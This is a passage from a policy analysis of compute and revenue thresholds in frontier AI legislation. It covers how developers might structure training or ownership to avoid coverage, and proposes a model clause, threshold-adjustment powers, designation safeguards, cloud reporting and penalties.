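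At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $110 million, so the spending condition exempts few developers now. But a developer with no other models could spread the run evenly over 15 months and spend only $88 million in any 12. If the price of computing halved, the run would cost $55 million and the developer would be exempt without any planning. A 36-month window like the FRONTIER Act's would prevent developers from becoming exempt by spreading out a run, but would only delay the exemptions caused by falling prices.

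Tiers reduce the incentive to stay below any one threshold if the lowest tier carries the cheapest duties. A law could require registration and incident reports above 10^25 operations, and safety frameworks and audits above 10^26. Fees could rise smoothly with spending. Some duties would still begin abruptly at a threshold, since a developer either has to wait for approval before a release or does not.

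Arnold and Bernardo also suggest letting developers apply for exemptions. A model might lose some of its duties if it had not contributed to a particular risk after months of use, or if people had mostly stopped using it. This would reduce over-inclusion without raising the threshold for everyone.

A regulator can see which developers are near a threshold only if registration starts below it. The FRONTIER Act registers only large developers, and *Congress moves at tech pace* would extend registration to all frontier developers. Both versions leave out a developer that reports, or would report, 9 × 10^25 operations. The bill's form also doesn't require a compute figure. It does require a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years, which would help the regulator find affiliates.

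A better form would require every developer above 10^25 operations to report the compute used on its largest model, how it counted that compute, and any larger run planned for the next year. The developer in the earlier accounting example, whose model came to 9.0 × 10^25 operations by one method and 11.5 × 10^25 by another, would have to disclose that it had left out an abandoned run. The regulator could then object before the model went on sale. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only 12 developers above 10^25 operations, so the number of forms would be manageable even if it grew several times over.

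### A model clause

The clause below combines several of these remedies. It is written for a law with SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

> (a) A developer's total for a model includes training by its affiliates. If the developer and its affiliates together use more than 10^25 operations, the total also includes the training of any earlier model whose parameters they started from. (b) If a developer or its affiliate trains a model in substantial part on the outputs of the developer's frontier model, the new model is presumed to be a frontier model unless the developer shows that it lacks the dangerous capabilities listed by the regulator. (c) "Affiliate" means a company that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. It also includes a company that the regulator finds, after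 a hearing, does not deal with the developer at arm's length. (d) After a hearing, the regulator may designate a developer if avoiding a threshold was a main purpose of how it arranged its training, ownership or accounts. Training a smaller model is not such an arrangement.

**A divided run.** Firm A publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and firm B, which has no connection to A, adds 3 × 10^25. Because B itself used more than 10^25 operations, its total under (a) is 1.2 × 10^26 and it becomes a frontier developer, while A does not. The clause does not cover a series of smaller additions. If three unrelated firms in turn each added 9 × 10^24 operations to A's model, the total would reach 1.17 × 10^26, but no firm would be covered unless the regulator could show under (d) that they had planned it.

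The rule could cover a firm that isn't trying to evade oversight, such as a medical software company that spends about $12 million to adapt an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The company would become a frontier developer even though most of the model's ability came from someone else. With revenue of $500 million or less, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties. A startup that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning would stay exempt.

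Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it private and sells a student model distilled from it with 10^24. Under (b), the company must treat the student as a frontier model unless it tests the student and shows that it lacks the listed capabilities. The same rule applies if a subsidiary does the work. If the company then distills the student into another model, that model falls under the same presumption unless the company has rebutted it for the student.

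But (b) does not cover an unrelated developer that copies the teacher's answers through fraudulent accounts. Designation under (d) would probably fail too, because that developer could say, usually truthfully, that it distilled the model to save money. The regulator would need a separate power to designate models based on their capabilities. A covered lab, meanwhile, might have to test a small, harmless student that only sorts customer complaints, though the cost should be low because the lab would already have the tests. The regulator would still need to define "substantial part", since a few thousand answers can have a large effect in fine-tuning.

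**A separated sales company.** Under (c), the regulator could treat TrainCo and SalesCo as affiliates, even though no one controls both, because TrainCo charges only $10 million for models that bring in $2 billion. SalesCo's revenue would then count, and TrainCo would become a large developer. If TrainCo charged $450 million instead, the price would look much more like one negotiated between independent companies. The clause might then not cover the arrangement, and TrainCo's own revenue would still be below the threshold.

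A startup might also give a famous company a steep discount to win its first customer. If the regulator mistook this for a disguised group, the customer's billions in revenue would make the startup a large developer. The startup could explain the discount at the hearing, but even a successful hearing may be expensive for a small company.

### Raising and lowering the threshold

Any figure in the threshold clause will go out of date. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's main definitions, but changing them requires a new bill from the legislature. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, but the dollar figures could have changed only with inflation.

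The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 51 of the AI Act. It can raise or lower the compute threshold through a delegated act. This type of regulation takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. But the Commission had not committed to any revision by April 2026, so it may not act quickly.

The FRONTIER Act's July text would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasoning. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

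Whether this one-way power works depends on how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. Suppose it takes D₀ operations today. Better algorithms divide that figure by e each year, while better defenses, such as patched software and screening of DNA orders, multiply it by g. After t years, the figure is

D(t) = D₀ × (g/e)^t

Suppose D₀ is 2 × 10^26, g is 3 and e is 2. After two years, the figure rises to 4.5 × 10^26. Each operation then carries less risk, so the Under Secretary could safely raise the threshold from 10^26. If defenses do not improve, g is 1 and the figure falls to 5 × 10^25. The threshold would then need to fall by at least half, and only Congress could lower it.

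The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the levels that best separate developers who present catastrophic risk from those who do not, taking better algorithms into account. But an Under Secretary who concluded that the right level was 5 × 10^25 would have no power to adopt it. The review held every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

States could not easily fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers about transparency, auditing or incident reports for catastrophic risk. This ban has no compute threshold, so it would protect a developer below the federal line from state rules even though the federal rules did not cover it. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the ban targets. ARI's blueprint would displace a state requirement only if a federal one covered the same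 conduct and was at least as protective.

A respectable argument for the one-way power is that it assures small companies an agency cannot bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. Arnold and Bernardo take the fear of overreach seriously but would address it with a purpose clause that limits what an update may cover. The clause might allow extensions only to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. Arnold and Bernardo also recommend reviews at fixed intervals, advance notice and public input.

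*Congress moves at tech pace* would reverse the power so that the Under Secretary could lower the compute threshold but not raise it. That would deal with more efficient training, but the law would cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing became cheaper. It seems better to let the regulator move the threshold in both directions within limits. For example, the regulator could review the threshold every two years and lower it by up to a factor of four each time, but never below 10^25. That would keep up with algorithms that halve the required compute every year, and a company whose model used 10^24 operations would know that only Congress could bring it under the law. ARI's blueprint similarly has the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as compute becomes a worse guide to capability.

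### Who should control the threshold

Thomas gives this job to the government supervisor because the SRO's members would gain from setting the threshold to suit themselves. In a September letter, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders more generally to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

Thomas notes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any government supervisor will be subject to political control. The SRO's board would be better protected from the president but would include people from the companies with the most at stake. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term.

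An administration could abuse the threshold by threatening to designate a company that had criticized it. It could also favor a company by raising a threshold. If a company had spent $15 billion over three years, for instance, raising the top tier's spending condition from $10 billion to $20 billion would free it from outside assessments. The FRONTIER Act makes such abuse harder by requiring public comment and by stating the thresholds' purpose, which gives a court a standard for reviewing the decision.

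Thomas proposes similar safeguards for the supervisor's power to change the SRO's rules: public comment, stated reasons, judicial review and limits on subject matter. These safeguards would suit changes to the threshold equally well. The SRO could still advise the supervisor, preferably in public, so that others could see whether the supervisor had simply adopted the members' position.

Designation needs more safeguards because it singles out one company and is hard to predict before training. The law could limit the surprise by listing the grounds for designation and giving the developer 90 days to comply, with no penalties for earlier conduct. It could also make the designation expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it on current evidence.

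The procedure could follow the FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders. A developer can request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of proof. Final orders lapse after 90 days unless renewed. Under ARI's stricter version, emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would also let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, though the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have.

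Litigation could still delay designation for years, as it did with large insurers. If a lawsuit suspended the duties automatically, a rich developer would have good reason to sue even with a weak case. If the duties continued, a wrongly designated company would have to comply until it won. The sensible compromise is to keep registration and audits in force during a lawsuit, because they do limited harm if the regulator is wrong, and to require a fast court decision before a designation can block a release for long.

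### Finding developers that hide above the line

The FRONTIER Act's audits would not find a developer that wrongly claimed to be below the threshold, because only large developers need an auditor. Auditors would get broad access to records, so Congress could require them to check the compute figure at little extra cost. A regulator could also require an independent count of compute from any developer that reported a total between half the threshold and the threshold itself.

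Records from cloud companies would give the regulator a separate check on what developers report. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that provide computing power, while SB 53 and RAISE apply only to model developers. A federal law could require cloud companies to report any customer that used more than 10^25 operations in a year, which is about 12 days of computing on 20,000 H100s. The regulator could add up reports from several providers and compare the totals with developers' registrations. The totals would include ordinary use of finished models, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove evasion.

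A regulator needs legal powers to question developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving the Commerce Department no power to issue subpoenas or to demand documents beyond the required reports. Under ARI's blueprint, an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure can prompt a special examination. This power should extend to any developer that the regulator reasonably suspects is above the threshold, because if it covered only frontier developers, a company could resist examination by disputing that it is one.

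Employees are the most likely source of such a suspicion, because they may know about an abandoned run or a private teacher model that does not appear in any outside record. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but it does not protect employees who do so. The earlier Great American AI Act draft protected workers across the AI industry and barred companies from making employees waive those protections. Industry-wide coverage matters because, if the law protected only employees of frontier developers, a worker who reported a false compute figure would first have to prove that the employer was covered.

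Penalties for reporting false figures must also be large enough to deter it. Suppose coverage costs a company $6 million a year and the regulator catches one false figure in five. The expected fine exceeds the saving only if the fine is more than $30 million for each year of evasion (6 ÷ 0.2). The FRONTIER Act's fine for false registration information is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which would be too low even if the regulator caught every case. The Act's main penalty, up to $1 million a day for each violation of the transparency and reporting duties, would be large enough.

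However, the bill's ban on false statements applies to reports about models, and those reports need not include a compute figure. A developer that considers itself below the threshold files nothing, so it makes no statement that could be false. Registration below the threshold would put a compute figure on record. ARI's blueprint would penalize developers that knowingly make false statements or fail to keep required records, but protect those that correct their own filing errors in good faith. That protection would be especially useful near the threshold, where an honest developer may find that its first estimate was 20% too low.
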